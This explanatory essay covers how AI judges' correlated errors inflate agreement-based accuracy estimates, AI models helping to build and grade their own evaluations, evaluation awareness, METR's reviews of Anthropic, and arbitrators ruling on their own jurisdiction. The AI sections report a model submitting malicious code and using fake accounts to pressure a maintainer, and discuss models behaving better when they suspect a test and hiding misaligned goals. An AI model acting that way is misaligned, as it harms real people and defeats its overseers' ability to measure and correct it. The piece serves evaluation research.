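The calculation needs many scans. With only 100, the second and third judges could easily agree on 57 instead of 62, and the first judge's estimated accuracy would then be 102%. An impossible estimate like this is at least a warning. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) uses such estimates to reject groups of judges whose errors are probably related. Treating the majority's answer as correct gives no such warning, because it always produces accuracies between 0% and 100%.

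### How shared errors break the method

The formula needs errors to be independent across the whole set of scans. Researchers often make a weaker assumption, which *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) calls conditional independence: among the scans with a tumour, one judge's errors are unrelated to another's, and likewise among the scans without one. That isn't enough for the formula. Suppose a fifth of the scans show a tumour, and each of three judges misses half the tumours but never raises a false alarm. Each is right 90% of the time. Even if they miss tumours independently, their errors all fall on the same fifth of the scans, so any two judges agree 90% of the time and the formula estimates their accuracy at about 95%. Corrada-Emmanuel objects to the 2014 solution on related grounds. His own method estimates accuracy separately for each type of case,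 but he reports that even small correlations remain a problem for it.

AI models' errors are substantially correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two AI-written responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relation. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Among three judges with 92% accuracy and that correlation, each pair would agree about 93.5% of the time. The formula would then estimate their accuracy at 96.6%, undercounting their errors by more than half.

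Buying models from different companies doesn't solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may set off fewer contradiction alarms partly because they make the same mistakes.

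A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a group with correlated errors is worth. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, that number is about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that were judging whether one sentence follows from another. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of the models' apparent shared errors may have been the people's.

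A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

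A committee could look for judges that work from different information, such as a blood test and a scan. It could also establish the right answers for a small sample and measure how often its judges are wrong together, much as Hossain and colleagues recommend. It can't calculate that figure from agreement rates alone, because for three judges with possibly related errors, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell's equations have seven unknowns and only four agreement rates. Platanios and colleagues propose choosing the solution in which errors are as independent as possible. This came within a few percentage points of the true values on their two data sets, but it is likely to be inaccurate for models that are known to make the same mistakes.

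### Work without a checker

Some work can be scored only against human opinion. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which is unrelated to TasteVal, models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Running every proposed study would be slow and expensive, so the benchmark's 92 answers come from experienced researchers. Another researcher would agree with about 77% of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%. Because the researchers' opinions are the answer key, the benchmark can show that a model's judgment matches theirs but not that it is better.

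Disagreement about what counts as a good result is harder to deal with than results that take a long time to arrive. Even a perfect record of what happened to similar patients wouldn't settle whether a dying patient should have an operation that offers two more months of life, mostly in hospital.

A system with a superb record on checkable work may not be as good at work that can't be checked, partly because the checker contributes to that record. If a system has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and the checker identifies the successful proof. Without a checker, the system still produces ten answers, but nobody knows which one to use. Developers can also use a checker to reward correct answers automatically in training, so models may improve fastest on tasks that have one.

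Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had been able to see their scores. But the drop is in the expected direction, and even these tasks had a definite score that the model could try to guess.

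In the Colombian study, however, the models that did best on multiple choice also tended to write the best free-text answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But no model scored above about 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers, while the best scored 0.905 on multiple choice. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because the written score measures overlap with an expert's answer and can penalise a correct answer that makes different points. Still, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. A checkable test may therefore be a good way to choose between AI systems for work that nobody can check, but it doesn't show that the best of them judges that work better than a person would.

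## When the tests of an AI depend on that AI

Someone has to write a test's questions, build the software that presents them and mark the answers. AI systems now do part of this work, and sometimes the system doing it is the one being tested. A committee that accepts the resulting score is relying partly on the system's own judgement, much as it would if it asked the system whether it could read CT scans.

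### Where AI does the work

Suppose the hospital commissions a test with 100 abdominal scans and a pass mark of 80. The system writes a full report on each scan, so somebody has to compare each report with what surgery or later scans revealed. The table lists the steps of such a test, with an example of AI's part in each. Most of the examples concern Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. They come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, and from the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

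| Step | At the hospital | AI's part in a recent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | Choosing the scans and settling the right answers | Anthropic used synthetically generated scenarios to test how Opus 4.6 behaved |
| Building the software | Presenting the scans and recording the reports | Opus 4.6 debugged the software for its own tests |
| Running the test | Dealing with crashes and missing files | Opus 4.6 fixed problems under time pressure |
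| Grading | Deciding whether each report is correct | An auditor built on Claude Opus 5.5 looked for rule-breaking in Opus 5.5's attempts at TasteVal |
| Interpreting | Deciding what the score means for the system's scope | Opus 4.6 helped to analyse its own results |

People still decided which safeguards Opus 4.6 needed, but they worked from results that the model had helped to produce. Specialist teams at Anthropic wrote a report on the model's capabilities, another team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the final decision.

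The score can be wrong even if the system isn't trying to cheat. Say the hospital's system gets 70 of the 100 scans right, and a closely related model does the grading. The grader accepts all 70 correct reports. It also accepts 12 of the 30 wrong ones, because it would have made the same mistakes, so the system passes with a score of 82.

Debugging can have a similar effect. Suppose the system gets 75 scans right, but faulty software records five correct reports as wrong and five wrong reports as correct, so the score is still 75. If whoever debugs the software investigates only the failures, they will find and fix the first five errors but miss the others, and the score will rise to 80. People make this mistake too, since a disappointing result is a natural place to look for bugs. An AI system that debugs its own test could make the same mistake much faster, in code nobody else has read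 closely.

### The Opus 4.6 episode

Anthropic itself disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "extensively", through its programming tool Claude Code, to debug the test software and analyse results. It said this created a risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the software meant to measure it. It also warned that teams in a hurry might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

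Anthropic thought the risk was small because it believed its training practices were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

Both reasons concern deliberate interference, so they don't cover the innocent errors in the hospital examples. The second is also partly circular, to the extent that the tests that found no bad goals ran on software the model had repaired. Still, successful sabotage would have been difficult, because the model would have had to make many small changes over many separate sessions, all pushing the results in a useful direction, without any engineer noticing.

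METR examined both claims in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It mostly agreed with the claim about training but found significant problems with the reasoning. Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although bad goals might also come from earlier stages of training. METR accepted that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous goals. But Anthropic's conclusion that there were none also depended on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from its testers. METR marked its own view of that claim as "uncertain".

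It nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. One reason was that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the test software.

METR also learned of a more ordinary fault in one of Anthropic's tests, which measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. The error had made the model look more dangerous, so it was hardly evidence of tampering, but it slightly raised METR's expectation of undetected faults elsewhere.

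The most important capability question was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had planned to rule this out if the model scored low enough on benchmark tasks. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the cut-off, so Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job with the software tools then available or likely soon. METR doubted that a small staff survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability. In another review that May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

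The company's later documents suggest that the difficulty has grown. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to reveal further progress. Asking employees reduces dependence on test software written or repaired by AI, but outsiders then have to trust the employees.

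### Evaluation awareness

Even flawless software can't prevent an AI system from behaving differently in a test. Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is probably being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

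Suppose the hospital tests whether its system ever signs off scans that it should leave to a radiologist. The system does this in 10% of ordinary cases, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, it would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of completing 100 test cases without a violation. If it suspects a test in 96 of them, only the other four can expose it, and its chance of a clean record is about 66%.

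That is the worst case, and AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and it may behave the same way regardless. If it suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, its behaviour in tests could also be a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere.

Evaluation awareness causes a different problem in tests of skill. A high score is still good evidence of ability if the system hasn't seen the answers, because suspecting a test can't help it read a scan it doesn't understand. A low score is less reliable, because the system may have held back. But the committee needs to know about both skill and conduct to decide the boundary. A system that reads most abdominal scans well could still be dangerous if it deferred on difficult ones only when it thought someone was checking.

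A belief that a situation isn't real may also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people during a cybersecurity test (AISI, 2026). It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replicated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people.

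Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference.

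Other companies have the same problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Developers can try to counteract this awareness, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6 by running some behavioural tests while inhibiting the model's internal representations of it. METR still thought Anthropic's risk report needed a deeper analysis of the problem, because the report relied so heavily on artificial scenarios.

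### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI at Anthropic. This matters to overseers because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

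Few outsiders have seen as much of an AI company's work as METR saw of Anthropic's. METR's summary, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

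METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

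Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure might have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration was even less certain.

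The estimate also depends partly on AI. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that "well-specified" tasks are ones that software or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Claude therefore probably helped to estimate its own effect on Anthropic's research.

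METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose the removals, say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material, and freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal."

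Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against showing them to a second reviewer who agrees to keep them secret.

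Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier work. Anthropic made five redactions in its report on Opus 4.6 and sabotage, and METR said the hidden material had little influence on its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, also found almost nothing important missing from the public account.

A public risk report can omit uncertainty that the private version includes, as an episode from August shows. Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the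 private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic both wrote the threshold for automated research and decided whether a model had crossed it. A few days after METR's report, it released Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that METR's estimate left Anthropic no basis for confidence in that conclusion. That seems right, but the estimate doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong. METR gave a range of plausible figures that extended well below two, attributed part of the acceleration to other causes, and included a newer internal model in its data.

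### Dependence on the AI and dependence on the company

An overseer can depend on an AI system without depending much on the company that owns it, or on the company without depending much on the system. If the hospital downloads an open model and has a second copy grade the first copy's reports, both copies could miss the same errors, even though no company influences the result. If the vendor's staff grade every report by hand and send the hospital only the total, the AI doesn't influence the grading, but the hospital has to trust the vendor's score.

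Many assessments depend on both AI and information from the developer. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), both helped. But the AI review could have missed something that a person would have caught, and the checklist was useful only if OpenAI answered it accurately.

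| Safeguard | Effect on dependence on the AI | Effect on dependence on the company |
|---|---|---|
| People regrade a random sample of answers | Reduces it | None, if the company chooses the people |
| Another developer's model does the grading | Reduces it, but the two models may share errors | Reduces it only if outsiders run the grading |
| An outside body runs the test on its own cases | None, if it uses the same AI to grade them | Reduces it |
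| Reviewers may disclose that the company made redactions | None | Reveals it but doesn't reduce it |
| A second reviewer sees the full evidence | None, unless that reviewer also checks the AI's work | Reduces it |
| Somebody records what happens in ordinary use | Reduces it | Reduces it only if the company doesn't control the record |

Regrading can take little work. In the earlier example, the grader accepted 82 reports, 12 of them wrong. Someone who rechecked a random 20 of the 82 against the surgeons' findings would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one mistake. The hospital could also plant some reports that it knows to be wrong and count how many the grader accepts. It could test repaired software on an older system whose accuracy it has already measured by hand. These checks work even if nobody can understand all the code.

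Outsiders can't regrade an AI's answers if the company won't share them. METR had a right to say that evidence was missing, which at least kept the public from mistaking the published report for the whole case, but its access depended on Anthropic's consent. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted at the time that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not used it. Legally required outside audits could make access less dependent on goodwill, though an auditor the company chooses and pays may still be reluctant to displease it.

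The hospital is in a stronger position than METR because it owns the scans and knows what happened to the patients. It can keep a set of cases the vendor has never seen, have its own staff grade the reports, and refuse to sign a purchase contract that would prevent the hospital from publishing the results.

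## How arbitrators rule on their own jurisdiction

Suppose the hospital signs a contract with the system's vendor, a company based abroad, to have chest X-rays read at a fixed price per film. One clause sends any dispute arising from the contract to arbitration, in which private judges chosen and paid by the parties give a binding ruling called an award. A year later, hospital staff run 2,000 CT scans through the system in a trial the two sides arranged by email. The vendor starts an arbitration to claim $80,000. The hospital replies that the trial had nothing to do with the contract, so the arbitrators have no right to decide the claim.

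The arbitrators are an obvious choice to rule on that objection, but all their power over the hospital seems to come from the contract. If they rule that the clause covers the trial, they are using a power the hospital says they don't have. If they rule that the contract never existed, it is hard to see what entitled them to rule on anything.

Nearly every modern arbitration law lets arbitrators rule on their own jurisdiction, an application of the principle of *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. The arbitrators rule first, but countries differ over when a court may intervene and how far it should defer to them.

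### Where the term comes from

The term "Competenz-Competenz" dates back to at least the 1860s, although some accounts trace the idea to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which opened in 1951. *Die Erfindung der »Kompetenzen«* (Schönberger, 2024), a review of a book on the history of German public law, mentions an 1869 pamphlet called "Competenz-Competenz?" by Hugo Böhlau, a conservative law professor in Rostock, who meant the title critically. Liberals wanted the new North German Confederation to have wide lawmaking powers, which it could extend at any time by amending its own constitution. They hoped, among other things, for a single civil law.

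Böhlau lost the argument. The constitution allowed amendments by legislation, although Prussia could in effect veto them. An 1873 amendment gave power over civil law to what was by then the German Empire. Albert Hänel, a law professor and left-liberal politician, soon adopted the term approvingly and made it central to his theory of the federal state.

These writers used *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* to mean a federation's power to give itself new powers. Arbitrators have a much weaker power. They can rule on the extent of their existing powers but can't properly add to them.

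### One objection from start to finish

In 1985, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on arbitration for countries to copy into their own statutes, and many have done so. Suppose the hospital's arbitration takes place in a country that enacted the current version unchanged.

The case begins when the hospital receives the vendor's request. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, each side appoints one arbitrator and those two appoint a third. The hospital can appoint its arbitrator without losing the right to object. If it appoints nobody within 30 days, the vendor can ask a court to make the appointment.

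Under Article 16, the hospital has to object by the time it submits its statement of defence, which is its written answer to the claim. If the arbitrators later took up a new subject, such as an unrelated software licence, the hospital would have to object as soon as that subject came up. The arbitrators can accept a late objection if they think the delay was justified.

The arbitrators can then rule on the objection before hearing the rest of the case. If they rule that they have jurisdiction, either side has 30 days to ask a court to decide the question, and nobody can appeal the court's decision. The arbitrators may continue in the meantime and even make an award, so the hospital can't stall the case just by going to court.

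Alternatively, the arbitrators can hear the whole case and rule on jurisdiction in the award itself. The hospital would then have three months to ask a court to set the award aside. It could also wait and oppose enforcement when the vendor sought it. If the award covered both unpaid X-ray fees and the CT trial, a court could set aside only the part about the CT trial.

Article 16 provides a route to court only when the arbitrators decide early that they have jurisdiction. If they decide that they don't, the vendor has to sue in an ordinary court. This difference makes some sense, because only a party wrongly forced into arbitration loses its right to a judge. But the vendor still loses something if it wanted arbitration to avoid the courts of the hospital's own country.

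The hospital might also go to court first and ask a judge to declare that it owes nothing. If the vendor objects in time, Article 8 requires the judge to send the parties to arbitration unless she finds that the arbitration agreement is void, inoperative or impossible to perform. The article doesn't specify how thoroughly she should investigate before making that finding, and this is one of the main points on which countries differ.

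### Separability

Now suppose the hospital argues that the whole contract is void because the vendor lied about the system's accuracy. The arbitration clause is part of that contract, so if the arbitrators agreed, they would apparently have no power to make that ruling.

Lawyers avoid this result by treating the arbitration clause as a separate agreement, a principle called separability. Under the Model Law, a ruling that the contract is void doesn't automatically void the clause. The arbitrators can therefore find that the vendor lied, declare the contract void and decide what each side owes the other.

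Separability is less useful if somebody forged the hospital's signature, because then the hospital agreed to neither the contract nor the clause. The arbitrators may still rule on the forgery, since Article 16 covers objections to the existence of an arbitration agreement. Their power to do so comes from the legislature that enacted Article 16, not from the agreement, which may not exist.

This resolves the logical puzzle. The statute lets the arbitrators answer the question whatever the answer turns out to be, and a wrong answer doesn't create an agreement that the hospital never made. In practice, though, a wrong answer could still cost the hospital money, so the UNCITRAL secretariat's explanatory note on the Model Law adds that the arbitrators' power is "of course, subject to court control".

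### When courts have to wait

*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor George A. Bermann in Support of Cross-Petitioner* (Bermann, 2020), submitted to the U.S. Supreme Court, distinguishes two effects of *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. The positive effect is that arbitrators may rule on their own jurisdiction. Without it, they might have to stop and wait for a court whenever someone challenged their jurisdiction, so anyone could delay the arbitration by raising a challenge. The negative effect is that courts must not decide the question until the arbitrators have ruled.

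A country can adopt the positive effect without the negative one, as Bermann says the United States has. The negative effect prevents arbitrators and judges from hearing the same argument at the same time. But people who never agreed to arbitrate may then have to go through an arbitration before a judge will listen to them.

The table shows roughly how three countries divide the decision.

| | Before the arbitrators rule | After the arbitrators rule |
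|---|---|---|
| France | A court steps in only if the defect is obvious | A court decides for itself |
| England | A court can decide in some cases | A court decides for itself, usually on the evidence the arbitrators had |
| United States, normally | A court decides for itself | A court decides for itself |
| United States, if the parties clearly gave the question to the arbitrators | A court sends the question to the arbitrators | A court overturns the ruling only in narrow circumstances |

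French law is the best-known example of the negative effect. Once arbitrators have taken a case, a French court must decline to hear it. Before then, the court may keep the case only if the arbitration agreement is manifestly void or manifestly doesn't apply. The hospital's objection about the CT trial would fail this test, because a judge would have to study the contract and the emails to know whether the objection was right.

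French courts still make the final decision on the arbitrators' jurisdiction. They examine it for themselves once there is an award, so a tribunal can't gain jurisdiction by ruling that it has it. But by then the hospital might have spent two years on an arbitration that should never have happened.

### England and the pilgrims' housing

The best-known English decision on the subject is the UK Supreme Court's *Dallah Real Estate and Tourism Holding Company v The Ministry of Religious Affairs* (2010). In 1995, Dallah offered to provide housing in Saudi Arabia for pilgrims from Pakistan. Pakistan's president set up a trust by ordinance, a form of law that lapses after four months, and in September 1996 Dallah signed a contract with the trust. The government didn't sign the contract, which mentioned it only as the guarantor of a loan and as a body to which the trust could transfer its rights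 and duties. The government fell that November, nobody renewed the ordinance, and in December the trust ceased to exist.

Dallah then brought an arbitration against the government itself, which denied throughout that it had agreed to arbitrate. Three arbitrators in Paris ruled in 2001 that the government was a "true party" to the contract, and in 2006 they awarded Dallah about $20.6 million.

When Dallah tried to collect the money in England, a judge heard three days of evidence and argument on whether the contract bound the government. French law governed the question because the arbitrators had sat in Paris. Each side called an expert on French law, and the two agreed that the test was whether everyone involved, including the government, had intended the government to be bound. The judge found no such shared intention and refused to enforce the award.

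The Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the result. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010) summarises the decision as holding that arbitrators may determine their own jurisdiction for their own purposes, but a court may still decide the question for itself. The law report in New Law Journal, *Arbitration—Award—Enforcement* (2010), puts it more strongly, describing the court as "entitled and indeed bound" to look again.

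The court also considered whether it could enforce the award anyway, since the statute provides only that a court "may" refuse. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Dallah Real Estate and Tourism Holding Company* (2010), the judges thought it would be remarkable if that word allowed a court to enforce an award after finding that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction to make it. Enforcement would have given three arbitrators in Paris authority over Pakistan because they had ruled that they had it.

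In February 2011, the Paris Court of Appeal considered the same events, also under French law, and refused to set the awards aside because it concluded that the government was bound. Dallah's awards were therefore valid in France but unenforceable in England. Independent review stops arbitrators from settling their own jurisdiction, but reviewers can still disagree with each other.

### How much should the court hear again?

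The award in *Dallah* was made abroad. The *Arbitration Act 1996* governs arbitrations based in England, Wales or Northern Ireland. Unless the parties agree otherwise, section 30 lets arbitrators rule on whether there is a valid arbitration agreement, whether the tribunal is properly constituted and which matters the parties have submitted to it. Section 67 lets a party challenge the ruling in court.

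Until recently, the challenge could be a complete rehearing, so a party that lost before the arbitrators could learn from the loss and bring better evidence to court. New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* describes a case in which arbitrators awarded $70 million after a week of evidence, and the losing side then overturned the award in court with new documents and witnesses. Ravi Aswani and Valya Georgieva, the lawyers who recount the case, present it as an example of inefficiency. The rehearing was expensive, but if the new evidence was sound, it also spared the losing side from paying $70 million under an award the arbitrators had no power to make.

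The Arbitration Act 2025 limits these rehearings. It applies to arbitrations that began on or after August 1, 2025, according to Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review* (2026). The amended section 67 allows court rules for cases where a party took part in the arbitration and the arbitrators have already ruled on its objection. Under these rules, the party can't raise new grounds or evidence unless it couldn't reasonably have done so earlier, and the court can't hear the same witnesses again. Judges may make exceptions in the interests of justice.

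The amended section limits what a judge may hear but does not require the judge to defer to the arbitrators, though the law firm Reed Smith's description of the change, as replacing a full rehearing with a review, could suggest that it does. If the arbitrators thought that the hospital's emails made the CT trial part of the contract, a judge who read the same emails could still disagree. How much evidence a reviewer sees is separate from the standard of review, meaning how wrong a ruling must be before the reviewer overturns it.

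Parliament also removed a way for parties to contest jurisdiction twice. Under section 32, a party can sometimes ask a court for an early ruling on jurisdiction. Chambers' *International Arbitration 2025* (2025) reports that this is now possible only if the arbitrators haven't yet ruled. Once they have, any court challenge must go through section 67.

These reforms make the first ruling matter more. The hospital would have to bring all its evidence to the arbitrators, even while arguing that they had no right to hear the case. The new limits don't apply to a party that stays away, which protects people who never agreed to arbitrate. But staying away is risky, because the arbitrators can proceed without that party.

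### Giving the question to the arbitrators

American courts largely defer to arbitrators' rulings on their own jurisdiction if the parties clearly agreed to let the arbitrators decide it. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *First Options of Chicago, Inc. v. Kaplan* (1995), a case about debts that followed the stock market crash of October 1987. Manuel Kaplan's investment company signed a document with an arbitration clause, but he and his wife didn't sign it personally. Arbitrators ruled that they had power over the couple anyway, and then ruled against them.

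The court separated three questions: whether the Kaplans owed the money, whether they had agreed to arbitrate that dispute, and who had the primary power to decide whether they had agreed. If the parties had agreed to let the arbitrators decide the second question, judges should overturn the arbitrators' answer only in narrow circumstances. Otherwise, judges should decide it independently.

The court added that judges shouldn't assume that people have given arbitrators this power without "clear and unmistakable" evidence. American courts usually favour arbitration when it is unclear whether a valid arbitration clause covers a particular dispute, but when it is unclear who should decide that question, they favour having a court decide it. Justice Breyer explained the difference by saying that people signing a contract may well think about which disputes will go to arbitration, but often don't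 think about who will rule on the arbitrators' powers.

The Kaplans had sent the arbitrators a written objection to their jurisdiction, and First Options argued that this amounted to letting the arbitrators decide the question. The court unanimously disagreed, because objecting to the arbitrators' jurisdiction did not mean agreeing to be bound by their ruling on it.

Fifteen years later, in *Rent-A-Center, West, Inc. v. Jackson* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a contract that did leave the question to the arbitrator. Antonio Jackson had signed an arbitration agreement as a condition of his job. When he sued his employer for discrimination, he argued that the agreement was too unfair to enforce. But one provision gave the arbitrator "exclusive authority" over disputes about whether the agreement was enforceable.

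The court applied separability to that provision. It treated the promise to let an arbitrator rule on the agreement as a separate agreement within the larger one, and enforced it because Jackson had challenged only the agreement as a whole. The vote was five to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010).

Justice Stevens, dissenting, compared the result to Russian nesting dolls and, according to SCOTUSblog, called it an "infinite severability rule". His worry was justified, because the reasoning becomes circular again. If Jackson was right that the whole agreement was too unfair to enforce, the provision giving the arbitrator power to decide that question might be unenforceable for the same reason. A court would have considered that argument if he had challenged that provision specifically, but few employees would know to do this, and the argument is harder to win.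 Limits on gathering evidence, for example, could ruin a discrimination claim but make little difference to an argument about whether a contract is fair.

*Henry Schein, Inc. v. Archer & White Sales, Inc.* (2019) concerned a contract that exempted lawsuits seeking an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) from arbitration. Archer & White sought an injunction along with damages, and lower courts kept the case because they thought the argument for arbitration was "wholly groundless". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this exception for groundless arguments. It held that if the parties have agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether a dispute must be arbitrated, courts must leave that decision to the arbitrator, even when the argument for arbitration is bad.

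American law is more favourable to arbitrators on this point than French law. A French court can keep a case if it sees an obvious defect in the arbitrators' jurisdiction before they take it, and it will review their jurisdiction later in any event. If an American court finds that the parties clearly delegated the question of jurisdiction to the arbitrators, it cannot keep the case on that ground or review their jurisdiction later.

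### How clear is clear?

The Supreme Court left open whether Archer & White had agreed to let arbitrators rule on their own jurisdiction. Its contract didn't mention who should decide this, but called for arbitration under the rules of the American Arbitration Association, one of which gives arbitrators that power. Most federal appeals courts that had considered the point thought that calling for these rules was a clear enough delegation.

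Bermann argued that a rule letting arbitrators decide their own jurisdiction isn't clear and unmistakable evidence that the parties meant to exclude the courts from that decision. Giving arbitrators a power doesn't take it away from the courts, and nearly every standard set of arbitration rules contains similar wording. If that wording were enough, the presumption in favour of the courts would apply to almost no cases. A party would lose its right to a judge's independent decision, both before and after the arbitration, because of a rule it had probably never read.

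This is a strong argument, and Bermann, who works as an arbitrator, was arguing for less power for his own profession. He also cited the American Law Institute's 2019 summary of arbitration law, which reached the same conclusion. Bermann was the summary's chief reporter, which makes its support less independent, although the institute's members approved it unanimously. The Supreme Court declined to hear his side's petition in 2020.

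A newer case involved two conflicting contracts. Users of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had accepted terms that sent every dispute to an arbitrator, including disputes about the arbitrator's powers. Some then entered a sweepstakes whose rules gave California courts "sole jurisdiction" over any controversy about it. In *Coinbase v. Suski* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a judge had to decide which contract governed.

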